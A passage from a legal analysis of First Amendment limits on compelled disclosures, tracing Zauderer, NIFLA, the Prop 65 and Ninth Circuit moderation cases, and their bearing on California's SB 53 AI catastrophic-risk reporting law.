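If the judge limits *Zauderer* review to laws that prevent deception, the law must pass intermediate scrutiny, because the box isn't misleading. Preventing allergic reactions is a substantial interest, but the state should expect to produce medical evidence that reactions occur and that labels help people avoid them. The company will argue that the state could have required labels to list only common allergens, or let companies post the full list online. The state can answer that some people react to uncommon ingredients and that shoppers choose what to buy in the store. With a decent record, the state probably wins. If its only stated reason had been that shoppers are curious about what they eat, *Amestoy* suggests that it would lose.

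Strict scrutiny would apply only if the judge held that the list wasn't commercial speech, which is hard to imagine for a food label but easier to imagine for a report on a website. The state could argue that preventing fatal reactions is a compelling interest, but it would struggle to show that the law is narrowly tailored, since most of the ingredients on the list endanger almost nobody. The company would say that the state could require a warning for dangerous allergens alone, or collect the recipes and publish them itself, as the Supreme Court suggested North Carolina could do with the fundraisers' figures. The state would have to prove that these alternatives would fail to protect people, which it probably couldn't do for the full list.

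## When is a statement about risk "controversial"?

Zauderer review covers only information that is "uncontroversial". The cereal maker's ingredient list is an easy case because nobody disputes what is in the box, but a company, a regulator and a cancer researcher can read the same studies and disagree about whether a product is harmful. Justice White didn't explain the word in 1985. He used it to describe Ohio's rule but left it out when he stated the test, as the Ninth Circuit observed in *CTIA* (2019), a case about cell-phone radiation. The word became a serious obstacle for states only after a dispute over pregnancy centers.

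### The two notices in *NIFLA v. Becerra*

Crisis pregnancy centers offer free services such as pregnancy tests and counseling, and aim to discourage women from having abortions. California had nearly 200 of them in 2015, when its legislature passed a law requiring two kinds of notice.

Clinics with a medical license had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion to women who qualified, and give them a county phone number. In Los Angeles County, the notice had to appear in 13 languages. Centers without a license had to state that the state hadn't licensed them and that they had no licensed medical provider. They had to post this notice at the entrance in 48-point type and include it in all their advertising.

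Two centers and NIFLA, a national association of such centers, asked for a preliminary injunction, and the lower courts refused. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding 5–4 that the centers would probably win against both notices.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, gave two reasons why Zauderer review didn't cover the licensed clinics' notice. First, California required the clinics to describe services that the state provided, whereas Ohio had required Zauderer to describe the terms of his own services. Second, the state's services included abortion, which Thomas called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He didn't explain what makes a topic controversial, or why the topic should matter if the statement is accurate.

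The notice then failed intermediate scrutiny. California wanted low-income women to learn about its programs, but it had exempted most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics without explaining why. It could also have advertised the programs itself. California replied that it had already tried a campaign and many eligible women still hadn't enrolled. Thomas found no evidence of this in the record, and added that a weak response wouldn't prove that advertising was inadequate, because the women might not have wanted the services or the state might not have spent enough.

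Thomas left open whether Zauderer review applied to the unlicensed centers' notice, because he thought the notice failed even that test. The state had to show a harm that was more than hypothetical, and it had no evidence that women mistook the centers' staff for licensed professionals. The notice was also too burdensome, because a center with a billboard saying "Choose Life" would have had to surround those words with 29 words from the state, in as many as 13 languages. The majority expressed no view on a similar notice that was better supported or less burdensome.

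### Breyer's warning about ordinary disclosure laws

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the ruling endangered much ordinary regulation. The majority had presumed the law unconstitutional because it made people convey a particular message, but nearly every disclosure law does that. Many of these laws also require statements unrelated to the speaker's own services, so they would fall outside the majority's exception. Breyer listed rules requiring hospitals to tell parents about child seat belts, buildings to post signs by elevators showing where the stairs are, and property owners to tell tenants how to dispose of garbage. He thought much of securities and consumer-protection law could be at risk too.

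Thomas answered that the ruling cast no doubt on "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", or on product disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Breyer expected this assurance to invite lawsuits. Thomas hadn't explained how to tell which warnings were open to challenge, or why California's law, which had health reasons behind it, didn't count as a health measure.

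Breyer also distinguished controversial topics from controversial statements. Americans disagree deeply about abortion, but in his view, whether California offers to pay for one is not "a fact of debatable truth". If the majority had accepted that distinction, "uncontroversial" would add little to "purely factual".

### Three readings of the word

Since Thomas offered no definition, judges and lawyers have been able to read "controversial" in at least three ways:

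- The topic is politically divisive. On this reading, a required statement about abortion is controversial however accurate it is.
- The truth of the statement is in dispute. A warning that a chemical causes cancer is controversial if reputable scientists doubt it, even if most voters have never heard of the chemical.
- The statement makes the speaker take a side. A clinic that exists to oppose abortion has to help patients obtain one, or a manufacturer has to tell customers that its product is dangerous when it believes otherwise.

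The licensed clinics' notice was controversial because of its topic and because it made the clinics take a side, but nobody disputed its truth. So under *NIFLA*, an accurate statement can be controversial. The case leaves open whether a divisive topic is enough when the speaker has no stake in the argument, and whether a purely scientific dispute counts at all. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the law forced people to contradict their deepest beliefs, which suggests that he objected most to making speakers take a side.

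The Supreme Court doesn't seem to have settled what "controversial" means since *NIFLA*. Sokhansanj and Arnold's June 2026 review of the law attributes the word's current scope to that case and the appeals courts that applied it, and cites no later Supreme Court ruling on its meaning. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. The law also required health warnings, which could have raised the question, but a lower court had already blocked them and they were not part of the appeal.

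The appeals courts have had to write their own definitions. In a 2024 ruling on picture warnings for cigarette packets, the Fifth Circuit treated a factual statement as controversial if its truth is unsettled or its subject raises a current political dispute. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings would govern a challenge to SB 53, developed its position in three cases about health warnings.

### Cell phones in Berkeley

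In 2015, Berkeley, California, required cell-phone stores to give customers a short notice. It stated that phones must meet federal guidelines for exposure to radio-frequency radiation, that customers might exceed those guidelines by carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra, and that the manual explained how to use the phone safely. An earlier version included a sentence about greater risk to children, but the city removed that sentence after a judge blocked it.

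No federal agency had found that phones in pockets were harming anyone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set its exposure limit at about one-fiftieth of the level that had caused ill effects in laboratory animals, and it acknowledged that exceeding the limit wasn't necessarily unsafe. It still required manufacturers to tell customers how far to keep a phone from the body, which Apple's manual for one early iPhone gave as 15 millimeters. Berkeley justified its notice by arguing that hardly anyone reads the manual.

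The Ninth Circuit had refused to block the notice before *NIFLA*, and the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of that decision. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit refused again, by two votes to one. Judge William Fletcher reviewed each sentence of the notice and found it true. He rejected the broadest reading of *NIFLA*, under which any fact connected to a controversial issue is itself controversial. In his view, the pregnancy-clinic notice was controversial because it "took sides in a heated political controversy" and made clinics convey a message contrary to their mission. Berkeley's notice did neither, because it summarized a warning that the federal government already required.

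Fletcher acknowledged a real disagreement about whether phone radiation is dangerous, and still called the notice uncontroversial. His ruling undercuts the disputed-truth reading less than it seems to, because CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had argued only that the notice was misleading, not that scientific disagreement made it controversial. Fletcher treated CTIA's silence on that point as an admission, so later judges could say that nobody had fully argued it.

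Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought customers would read the notice as a whole rather than sentence by sentence. In her view, a notice that begins and ends with safety, and mentions radiation and pockets in between, leads people to think that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe. Berkeley had no evidence that it was unsafe and denied that the notice implied it.

When the industry appealed, Berkeley argued that Thomas's sentence about health and safety warnings exempted its notice from heightened scrutiny. CTIA (2019) replied that the Court had not held this, and that a city can't avoid the First Amendment by calling its message a safety warning. It also asked the justices to decide whether accuracy is enough when a statement is controversial. They declined to hear the case in December 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTIA* page. The following year, the trial judge ruled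 against Berkeley on a different ground, holding that federal law preempted the notice.

### Acrylamide and glyphosate

The two later cases involve Proposition 65, a law California voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list. The usual warning is that the chemical is "known to the State of California to cause cancer". A business that doesn't warn risks penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. A business can avoid this duty by proving that lifetime exposure would give cancer to no more than one person in 100,000, but doing so means hiring experts and perhaps going to trial.

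California must add a chemical to the list if the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which works with the World Health Organization, classifies it as a carcinogen, even if the state's own scientists disagree.

Acrylamide forms naturally when people cook certain foods, such as French fries. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued in 2019 to stop the warnings about it. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Cal. Chamber of Com. v. CERT* (2022). CERT is a private group that had been enforcing the law in court. The panel was unanimous but asked only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion, as the law firm BCLP's *Ninth Circuit Upholds The Injunction Against New Cal Prop 65 Acrylamide Cases* explains.

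Government agencies mostly supported the warning. IARC, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Toxicology Program had all classified acrylamide as some level of carcinogen. The American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute and an epidemiologist who had reviewed 56 studies were on the other side, according to the Ninth Circuit's later summary of the record in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The judges in the acrylamide case saw a "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources". They held that the warning was controversial because it elevated one side of an unresolved debate, and misleading because "known" has a technical meaning under Proposition 65 that shoppers wouldn't guess.

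Acrylamide is not a political issue, so by calling the warning controversial, the court adopted the disputed-truth reading that Fletcher had seemed to reject three years earlier. Judge Daniel Calabretta then made the injunction permanent on May 2, 2025. His summary, which the law firm Farella Braun + Martel quotes in *District Court Issues Permanent Injunction Enjoining Enforcement of Prop 65 Warning Requirements*, combines two of the readings: the warnings described acrylamide as carcinogenic despite "vigorous scientific debate", and they made businesses express that view although they disagreed with it. The business group CalChamber (2025) reports that Calabretta also worried at the hearing that an average consumer would take the warning as proof of a definite risk.

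Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, was a weaker case for the state because most agencies disagreed with IARC. In March 2015, 17 experts met at IARC for a week and classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals. The EPA disagreed, as did regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. California's own Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, which had to list glyphosate after IARC classified it, had twice studied it in drinking water and found it unlikely to cause cancer.

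Farm groups and Monsanto, which makes Roundup, sued in 2017. California proposed one wording after another:

| Version | What buyers would have learned | Why judges rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | California knows that glyphosate causes cancer | Misleading use of "known" |
| First 2018 alternative | California law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | Essentially the same message |
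| Second 2018 alternative | IARC sees a cancer hazard, and the EPA has tentatively concluded otherwise in a draft | Made the evidence look balanced, or tilted toward cancer |
| Version offered at summary judgment | California "knows" this because of IARC's finding, though the EPA thinks cancer unlikely | Kept "known" and still favored one side |
| 2022 regulation | IARC thinks cancer probable, the EPA and others think it unlikely, and exposure affects "your potential risk" | Still suggested that glyphosate was unsafe and that science was evenly split |

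The last version contained no obviously false sentence. Judge Consuelo Callahan, writing for a 2–1 majority of the Ninth Circuit, rejected it because of its overall message, the approach Friedland had taken in dissent in the Berkeley case. She also objected to the word "risk" because IARC had identified only a hazard, meaning that glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure. A risk is the likelihood that it will do so at the levels people encounter, and no agency had found such a risk.

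Callahan explained that a statement can be controversial both objectively, because the science is in dispute, and subjectively, because the speaker objects to the message. She wrote that a statement can be uncontroversial without unanimous agreement, but that IARC stood nearly alone in its finding. She distinguished Berkeley's notice because it restated an undisputed federal requirement, while California wanted companies to repeat a disputed scientific finding.

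The warning then faced intermediate scrutiny, where the scientific dispute counted against the state again. Callahan reasoned that warning people about a risk no regulator had confirmed did not directly advance public health, and that the state could post its opinion on its own website. When a state loses Zauderer review because the science is disputed, judges may therefore also treat the dispute as a reason to doubt that the disclosure does any good.

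None of the three readings explains all four disclosures perfectly:

| Required statement | Politically divisive topic? | Truth in dispute? | Speaker made to take a side? | Uncontroversial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed clinics' notice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Berkeley's phone notice | No | Not the sentences, but the danger they hint at | Not according to the majority | Yes |
| Acrylamide warning | No | Yes, with agencies and experts divided | Yes | No |
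| Glyphosate warnings | Not mainly | Yes, with most agencies against the warning | Yes | No |

Defining a controversial statement as one that makes the speaker take a side fits the case outcomes best, but that definition may be too broad to be useful. Judge Mary Schroeder, dissenting in the glyphosate case, pointed out that every warning about a product conflicts with the manufacturer's mission to sell it. Callahan answered that the companies' disagreement mattered because most authorities currently shared it. On her account, a company can't make a warning controversial merely by disliking it, and whether the warning is controversial depends mostly on the quality of the scientific dispute.

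### Is catastrophic AI risk controversial?

Catastrophic AI risk is a less partisan subject than abortion, although politicians disagree about it. Governors of three states have signed laws that treat it as serious enough to report on, and a Republican and a Democrat wrote one of the broadest draft bills in Congress. But Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain favorable regulation. A judge looking for a political controversy could find one, but the dispute is largely about how much to regulate, which doesn't necessarily make a test result a political statement.

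Experts disagree more deeply about the danger itself. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave a lower chance. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about 100 experts with the backing of 30 countries, described a similar division over whether people could lose control of AI. Some experts found this implausible, some found it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

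Industry leaders disagree too. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears.

A state-written warning that "this AI model may cause a catastrophe" would probably fail under the acrylamide and glyphosate rulings. The evidence is arguably even less settled than it was for acrylamide, which three agencies had examined and classified. No body equivalent to IARC or the EPA classifies AI models by how likely they are to cause mass casualties.

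SB 53, however, requires a large developer to summarize its own assessments, not to repeat a prescribed warning like that. Researchers who disagree about AI risk in general may not disagree about a particular sentence in the summary. Even if they disagree completely about the risk of extinction, they can agree that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly. They may also agree more about some dangers than others. A judge could find the risk of AI helping with cyberattacks well documented and the risk of losing control of AI speculative, although both appear in the same statutory definition.

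Under Callahan's distinction between hazard and risk, a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen resembles a finding of hazard, because it shows what the model can do under certain conditions. The risk that someone will succeed in using it that way depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work and what else the attacker needs. SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic *risk*, so a company can't satisfy it with capability scores alone. A challenger could argue that publishing the scores under the heading of catastrophic risk suggests a danger that nobody has established, much as the glyphosate warning did.

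The state's best answer is that SB 53 leaves the conclusion and the wording to the company. Monsanto had to pass on a finding it rejected, whereas an AI developer can say its model's risk is negligible if it has honest grounds for that conclusion. Most leading developers published safety frameworks before the law required them, which makes it harder for those companies to argue that the subject is contrary to their mission.

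A company could still object that the state chose and defined the subject. The Ninth Circuit took a similar objection seriously in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned reports on content moderation, and framing also matters to the court's ruling on climate-risk reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to require businesses to adopt the government's framing of contested issues. They also suggest that judges may be informally distinguishing disclosures that portray a product as harmful from those that explain how it works, though a catastrophic-risk summary does some of both.

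Two arguments that helped Berkeley would be harder to make for an AI law. Berkeley repeated a federal safety requirement that nobody disputed, but AI developers have no comparable federal exposure limit to report against. The city could also point to Thomas's protection for warnings "long considered permissible", which would be harder to invoke for AI risk disclosures because the first state law requiring frontier developers to publish risk assessments took effect only in January 2026.

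### Can an industry create the controversy?

If scientific disagreement is enough to remove a disclosure from Zauderer review, companies have a reason to create disagreement. Schroeder raised this concern in her glyphosate dissent, citing *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The book describes how tobacco companies and others paid for research that made established dangers look uncertain. Schroeder thought a statement could be uncontroversial without scientific unanimity. Callahan conceded in a footnote that the concern might have some validity, but the Ninth Circuit majority saw no sign that anyone had manufactured the dispute over glyphosate.

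The footnote makes a fair but limited point. Callahan relied on public regulators in many countries, not on studies that Monsanto had paid for, and the acrylamide panel asked for disagreement among *reputable* sources. A judge who applies that standard carefully should be able to discount a few hired skeptics. The standard also protects companies from the real danger of being made to warn about minor or unproven risks. Friedland cautioned in the Berkeley case that such warnings make people ignore warnings in general.

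Even so, regulators' conclusions can be less solid than they appear. In 2022 a different Ninth Circuit panel threw out part of the EPA's glyphosate decision because the agency lacked substantial evidence that the chemical was unlikely to cause cancer. Schroeder thought this was a strong reason to send the case back to the trial judge. Callahan noted that the EPA still held its view and intended to explain it better.

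A rule that requires consensus also tends to delay warnings. When a danger is new, the evidence is thin and honest scientists disagree. By the time they agree, many people may have been exposed. Callahan accepted that waiting has risks but thought evolving science was "all the more reason" to protect speakers. Her argument is more persuasive when the state makes a company endorse a conclusion than when it asks for accurate information that would help people reach one. Judges could instead deal with far-fetched warnings by asking whether the disclosure is accurate, then striking it down as unjustified or unduly burdensome if the danger is too remote.

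The disagreement over AI risk is hard to attribute to the industry, since some of the most alarming predictions come from people who run AI companies and some of the doubters are independent academics. But if disagreement can make a risk statement "controversial," developers still have an incentive to prolong it. A developer could fund skeptical research, disown its earlier statements about danger, or stop publishing results that would help outsiders judge who is right.

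That last possibility distinguishes AI from glyphosate, which any well-equipped laboratory can buy and study. Much of the evidence about an unreleased model exists only inside the company that trained it. If courts let companies withhold test results because the danger is uncertain, the withholding will help keep it uncertain. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to publish measurements, but a weaker one for also requiring them to say what the measurements mean.

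## Why did the Ninth Circuit block California's content-moderation reports and child-safety assessments?

Before California required AI developers to report on catastrophic risk, it passed two laws requiring internet companies to report on other harms. The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to assess whether their services could harm children. Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587) required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar material. The same three Ninth Circuit judges heard both appeals on July 17, 2024, and ruled against the main reporting duty in each law in opinions issued 19 days apart. Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions, and no judge dissented.

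Both opinions would govern a challenge to SB 53, but their scope is unclear. Depending on how they are read, they could leave most AI safety reporting unaffected or put at risk any law that requires a company to give its opinion about a danger.

### The child-safety assessment

California's legislature passed the Design Code unanimously in 2022. It covers businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering a new service of that kind, a business had to complete a Data Protection Impact Assessment, which sounds like a privacy exercise. The Act did describe the risk in those terms, as "material detriment to children" arising from the way a company manages data. But most of the eight questions went well beyond data. To the extent that they applied, the company had to address whether:

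- the product's design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content;
- the design could lead to harmful contacts with other people;
- the design could let children witness, take part in or suffer harmful conduct;
- the design could let a harmful contact exploit them;
- the product's algorithms could harm children;
- its targeted advertising could harm them;
- it used design features to make people use it more, or for longer;
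- it collected or processed children's sensitive personal information, and if so how and why.

The company then had to write a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the identified risks before any child used the service. The state's attorney general could demand copies of the assessments. Penalties were up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022. The trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, blocked the whole Act in September 2023, and California appealed.

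### Why the assessment faced strict scrutiny

California argued that the assessment was incidental to the Act's rules about data, and that completing one didn't make a business express any message. Smith (2024), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, held that it did, because the assessment required companies "to opine on potential harm to children". At the hearing, the state suggested that a company could estimate the chance of children seeing harmful material without giving an opinion on what is harmful. Smith thought this impossible. In the state's own example, a student researches eating disorders for a school project, and the service then shows the student more posts about them. The company can't tell whether this creates a risk until it decides whether the extra posts are harmful.

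Smith also found that the Act turned companies into "censors for the State", because a company that identified harmful content had to plan how to protect children from it. The state objected that the duty to reduce risks didn't mention content. But the Act defined those risks by reference to the eight questions, most of which concerned content or stand-ins for it. Smith compared the Act to a Dallas law, reviewed by the Supreme Court in 1968, that made cinemas tell the city whether their films were suitable for children.

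The assessments stayed confidential even after a company gave them to the attorney general. The First Amendment still applied, because in 2021 the Supreme Court had applied it to information that charities had to give only to the state. Confidentiality mattered later in the analysis, since a private report burdens a company less than a public one. But it also weakened the state's claim that the law would work, because a confidential report can't inform the public about how companies use children's data.

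Freeman had found it hard to decide whether the assessment was commercial speech, and had assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied because she thought the Act failed it anyway. Smith found it easy to decide that it wasn't. The assessment wasn't an advertisement, and a company had no clear economic motive to write it. It also went beyond the company's own product to "highly controversial issues of public concern", including the harm that might come from what other people said online. A company's opinions about its services aren't commercial speech just because the services make money. The assessment therefore faced strict scrutiny.

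The state wanted to protect children from unwanted material such as videos promoting self-harm, and Smith assumed that this interest was compelling. He still found that the law would probably fail, because the state had less restrictive ways to pursue that interest. It could encourage companies to offer voluntary filters, teach parents and children to use them, and rely on existing criminal laws. It could also require disclosures about data practices and product design that didn't depend on whether children might see something harmful. Smith quoted a list from an American Civil Liberties Union brief of material that a company might have to treat as potentially harmful under the law, including online mental health communities, news about war and school shootings, and teenagers' own posts about a breakup or a death in the family.

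Filters and lessons for parents could replace the plan to reduce risks, but they are a poor substitute for the report because they wouldn't reveal which products are dangerous. Only the narrower disclosure would serve California's other stated aim of making companies examine their products before children use them.

### Risk assessments that don't concern content

The Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology warned the court in a brief that a ruling against the child-safety assessments would threaten the impact assessments common in other privacy laws, starting with the California Consumer Privacy Act. Smith called the concern "misguided". Regulations under that Act require businesses that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year to disclose figures, such as how many people asked to see, correct or delete their data. Smith wrote that counting requests is very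 different from giving an opinion on what might harm a child.

He added that it "might not create a problem" to require companies to measure and disclose "certain types of risks potentially created by their services". He distinguished the Design Code because it required companies to report "the risk that children will be exposed to disfavored speech online". In a footnote, he left open whether a shorter assessment would be valid if it covered only the collection of sensitive data and features that prolong use.

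This passage is the most helpful part of the opinion for a state defending an AI law, but its "might not" wording is not a holding. The comparison was also a little uneven. It contrasted the Design Code's questions with the counts required by the Consumer Privacy Act, but the latter also provides for regular risk assessments, which require judgment as well as counting. Smith mentioned those assessments only in passing.

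### The content-moderation report

AB 587 also dates from 2022. It applies to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million, and it required them to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether the terms defined each of six categories, and if so how:

- hate speech or racism;
- extremism or radicalization;
- disinformation or misinformation;
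- harassment;
- foreign political interference;
- distribution of controlled substances, which the legislature added in 2023.

The company also had to describe any policies it had for these categories and report how many items it had flagged, how many it had removed or made less prominent, how often people had viewed and shared those items, and how often users had appealed and won. A company that left out or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

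X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023. Judge William Shubb refused to block the law that December because he thought it passed Zauderer review. He admitted that the reports didn't easily fit the usual definition of commercial speech, since they weren't advertisements and companies had no particular economic motive to provide them. But the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had applied Zauderer review to disclosure requirements in Texas and Florida social media laws, and he followed their approach.

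Shubb found the reports purely factual because a company only had to identify policies it already had. He relied on the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Berkeley's cell-phone notice to find them uncontroversial. He considered the burden acceptable because no company had to adopt any of the six categories. He also found that the reports would help people decide where to get and share news.

The Ninth Circuit reversed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) held that AB 587 made companies restate their practices "in language prescribed by the State", and so implicitly give an opinion on how to treat controversial speech. He accepted that terms of service might be commercial speech, but thought a company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were different in kind. The Ninth Circuit's broader definition of commercial speech covers the terms of a transaction, but he thought an AB 587 report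 expressed an opinion about those terms.

Judge Smith gave political examples of what the reports would reveal, such as whether a company considered campus protest rhetoric to be hate speech or posts about election fraud to be misinformation. California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith asked "transparency into what?" and imagined a law that required a platform to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users might choose a platform on that basis, he reasoned, but the disclosure still wouldn't be commercial speech.

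AB 587 required companies to provide definitions, descriptions and numbers, but not reasons for their policies. The Ninth Circuit's ruling depends on the plausible idea that a definition of hate speech already contains an opinion. But many ordinary business policies contain opinions too. A bank's rules for spotting suspicious payments reflect its views about what fraud looks like, and few people would call a summary of those rules political speech. The subject of the policies seems to have mattered at least as much as the presence of an opinion.

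A company could also have complied by reporting that it had no definitions. Smith thought this option didn't change the nature of the speech, and noted that the company would face criticism either way.

The ruling covered the statistics as well as the definitions. Smith grouped them together because the statute organized both by the same six categories. A company has to decide what extremism is before it can count the extremist posts on its platform, so even an accurate count can depend on a contested judgment.

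California didn't argue that the reports could survive strict scrutiny, so Smith dealt with that question briefly. He suggested two narrower disclosures that would still inform users. A company could state whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or release a sample of removed posts without explaining why it had removed them. In a footnote, he declined to say whether either would be constitutional.

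### What happened to the two laws

California settled with X on February 24, 2025, according to a Tech Policy Press case tracker. In the agreement, quoted by Courthouse News, the state agreed that the provisions about the six categories violate the First Amendment "facially and as applied to plaintiff". It also agreed to pay almost $350,000 of X's legal fees. The trial court entered its final judgment in March and permanently blocked those provisions, according to *Xed Out*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Because the state settled, the Supreme Court never reviewed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

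AB 587 still requires companies to publish their terms of service and tell the state about changes twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*. Jesse Gabriel, the legislator who wrote the law, was disappointed but glad that important provisions had survived. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, law professor Eric Goldman called the remaining law "a smoldering wreck" and doubted that the state would want to enforce it, since individual companies would still have strong constitutional objections.

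In 2024 the panel upheld the block on the Design Code's impact assessment but lifted it from most of the other provisions, because Freeman hadn't examined their full range of applications. NetChoice then challenged the law's definition of which businesses it covers. It argued that the whole law regulates speech, because a business has to evaluate its content to decide whether children are likely to use its service. Freeman agreed and blocked all of it again.

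On March 12, 2026, the same three judges reversed most of her second order. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2026) explained that the Act can cover a business simply because its audience data show many young users, whatever it publishes. California had suggested that the definition might reach ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps, and NetChoice had no evidence about how the Act would apply to them. The panel kept the block on limits to the use of children's data and on "dark patterns" (manipulative interface designs) because the wording was too vague, without ruling that the limits violated free speech.

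The impact assessment requirement wasn't part of this appeal and remained blocked. Smith used it as a contrast because it had raised the same First Amendment issues for every business it covered. Each of them had to assess whether there was a risk, even if it found none.

That contrast suggests that a company would do better to challenge only SB 53's duty to publish risk summaries than to challenge the whole Act, because every large developer has to fulfill that duty in much the same way. If the challenge succeeded, the consequences for the rest of the Act would also be easier to predict than they were for the Design Code, because SB 53 has a severability clause and the Design Code doesn't.

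Lawyers disagreed about who had gained more from the 2026 ruling. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) emphasized that several of the Act's most consequential provisions were still blocked. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), pointed out that the state had agreed to pause enforcement temporarily the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge, so the Act might remain unenforceable for some time. The privacy group EPIC thought the industry had won little, arguing in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the legislature could rewrite the vague terms and keep the substance.

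### New York's similar law

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act also makes social media companies disclose how they monitor hate speech, extremism, harassment, disinformation and foreign political interference. X sued there too, and told the court in December 2025 that the law was the same as California's in all material respects, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025).

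Judge John Cronan in Manhattan rejected the argument that had won in the Ninth Circuit and dismissed X's case on August 26, 2026 (Stempel 2026, Reuters). X had claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by threatening it with lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". The conflict could last for some time, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind judges in New York and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

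The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has already considered a related question in *Volokh v. James* (2025). After a mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022, New York passed a separate Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social media networks to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct". Eugene Volokh, a legal blogger, and the video site Rumble challenged the law, and the court found that their challenge depended on what the law meant.

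The Second Circuit said the law would pass *Zauderer* review if a network could publish whatever moderation policy it had. The judges wrote that such policies might be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". Following *X Corp.*, they said the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny if a network had to build its policy around the state's definition of hateful conduct. That definition included speech that humiliates or vilifies a group, which could cover satire and political campaigning.

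The judges asked New York's highest court which meaning was correct. On June 23, 2026, that court held that networks don't have to follow the state's definition, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). The state court was divided, but in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law*, Mann and Polster (2026) expect the law to stand because of the ruling.

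*Volokh* could help a state defend a requirement to publish an AI safety framework, since a framework is also a policy that the company chooses for itself. It could especially help New York, because appeals in a challenge to the RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit. FIRE's *Volokh v. James* explains that the dissenting judge thought the state could fine a network for departing from its own published rules, which would give officials power over its moderation decisions. (FIRE is a free-speech group, and one of its lawyers argued NetChoice's 2024 appeal.) The majority answered that the Hateful Conduct Law allows no such penalty. SB 53, however, does penalize large developers for departing from their own frameworks. A state could reply that this penalty regulates what a company does rather than what it publishes.

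### The narrow reading and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, the two 2024 rulings protect a company's editorial judgment about other people's speech. California lost because it made companies decide which posts were harmful, hateful or false and report those judgments to the state. Under this reading, an AI safety report is different because the developer describes what its own product can do.

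Smith's discussion of the Consumer Privacy Act is the best evidence for the narrow reading. He told other states not to worry about their impact assessments and explained that the problem was "disfavored speech". In *X Corp.* he stressed that the categories were politically fraught, and he distinguished the Texas and Florida laws because they required companies to describe their moderation without referring to particular controversial categories. The Second Circuit used *X Corp.* similarly in *Volokh*, where it objected to making networks work with the state's definition of bad speech.

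The Ninth Circuit's later ruling on Oregon's drug-price law also fits the narrow reading better. The court treated explaining a price increase as commercial speech, even though it looks a lot like giving reasons for a policy.

On the broad reading, the state can't make a company give its opinion on any contested harm unless the law survives strict scrutiny. Some of the court's language is broad enough to support this. In *NetChoice*, before considering censorship, Smith found that the duty to give opinions on harm compelled speech. He classified the "subjective opinions" in the assessment as noncommercial and wrote that the state had no need for the "forced creation and disclosure of highly subjective opinions" about content-related harm. In *X Corp.*, he worried that under a looser rule, almost any compelled disclosure about a business's activities would count as commercial speech, however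 political it was.

The Ninth Circuit blocked AB 587 even though the law didn't make companies remove any content. The Design Code, by contrast, made companies plan to protect children from content they identified as harmful. Censorship therefore wasn't essential to the result, so a state can't save an AI reporting law merely by showing that companies remain free to release whatever models they like.

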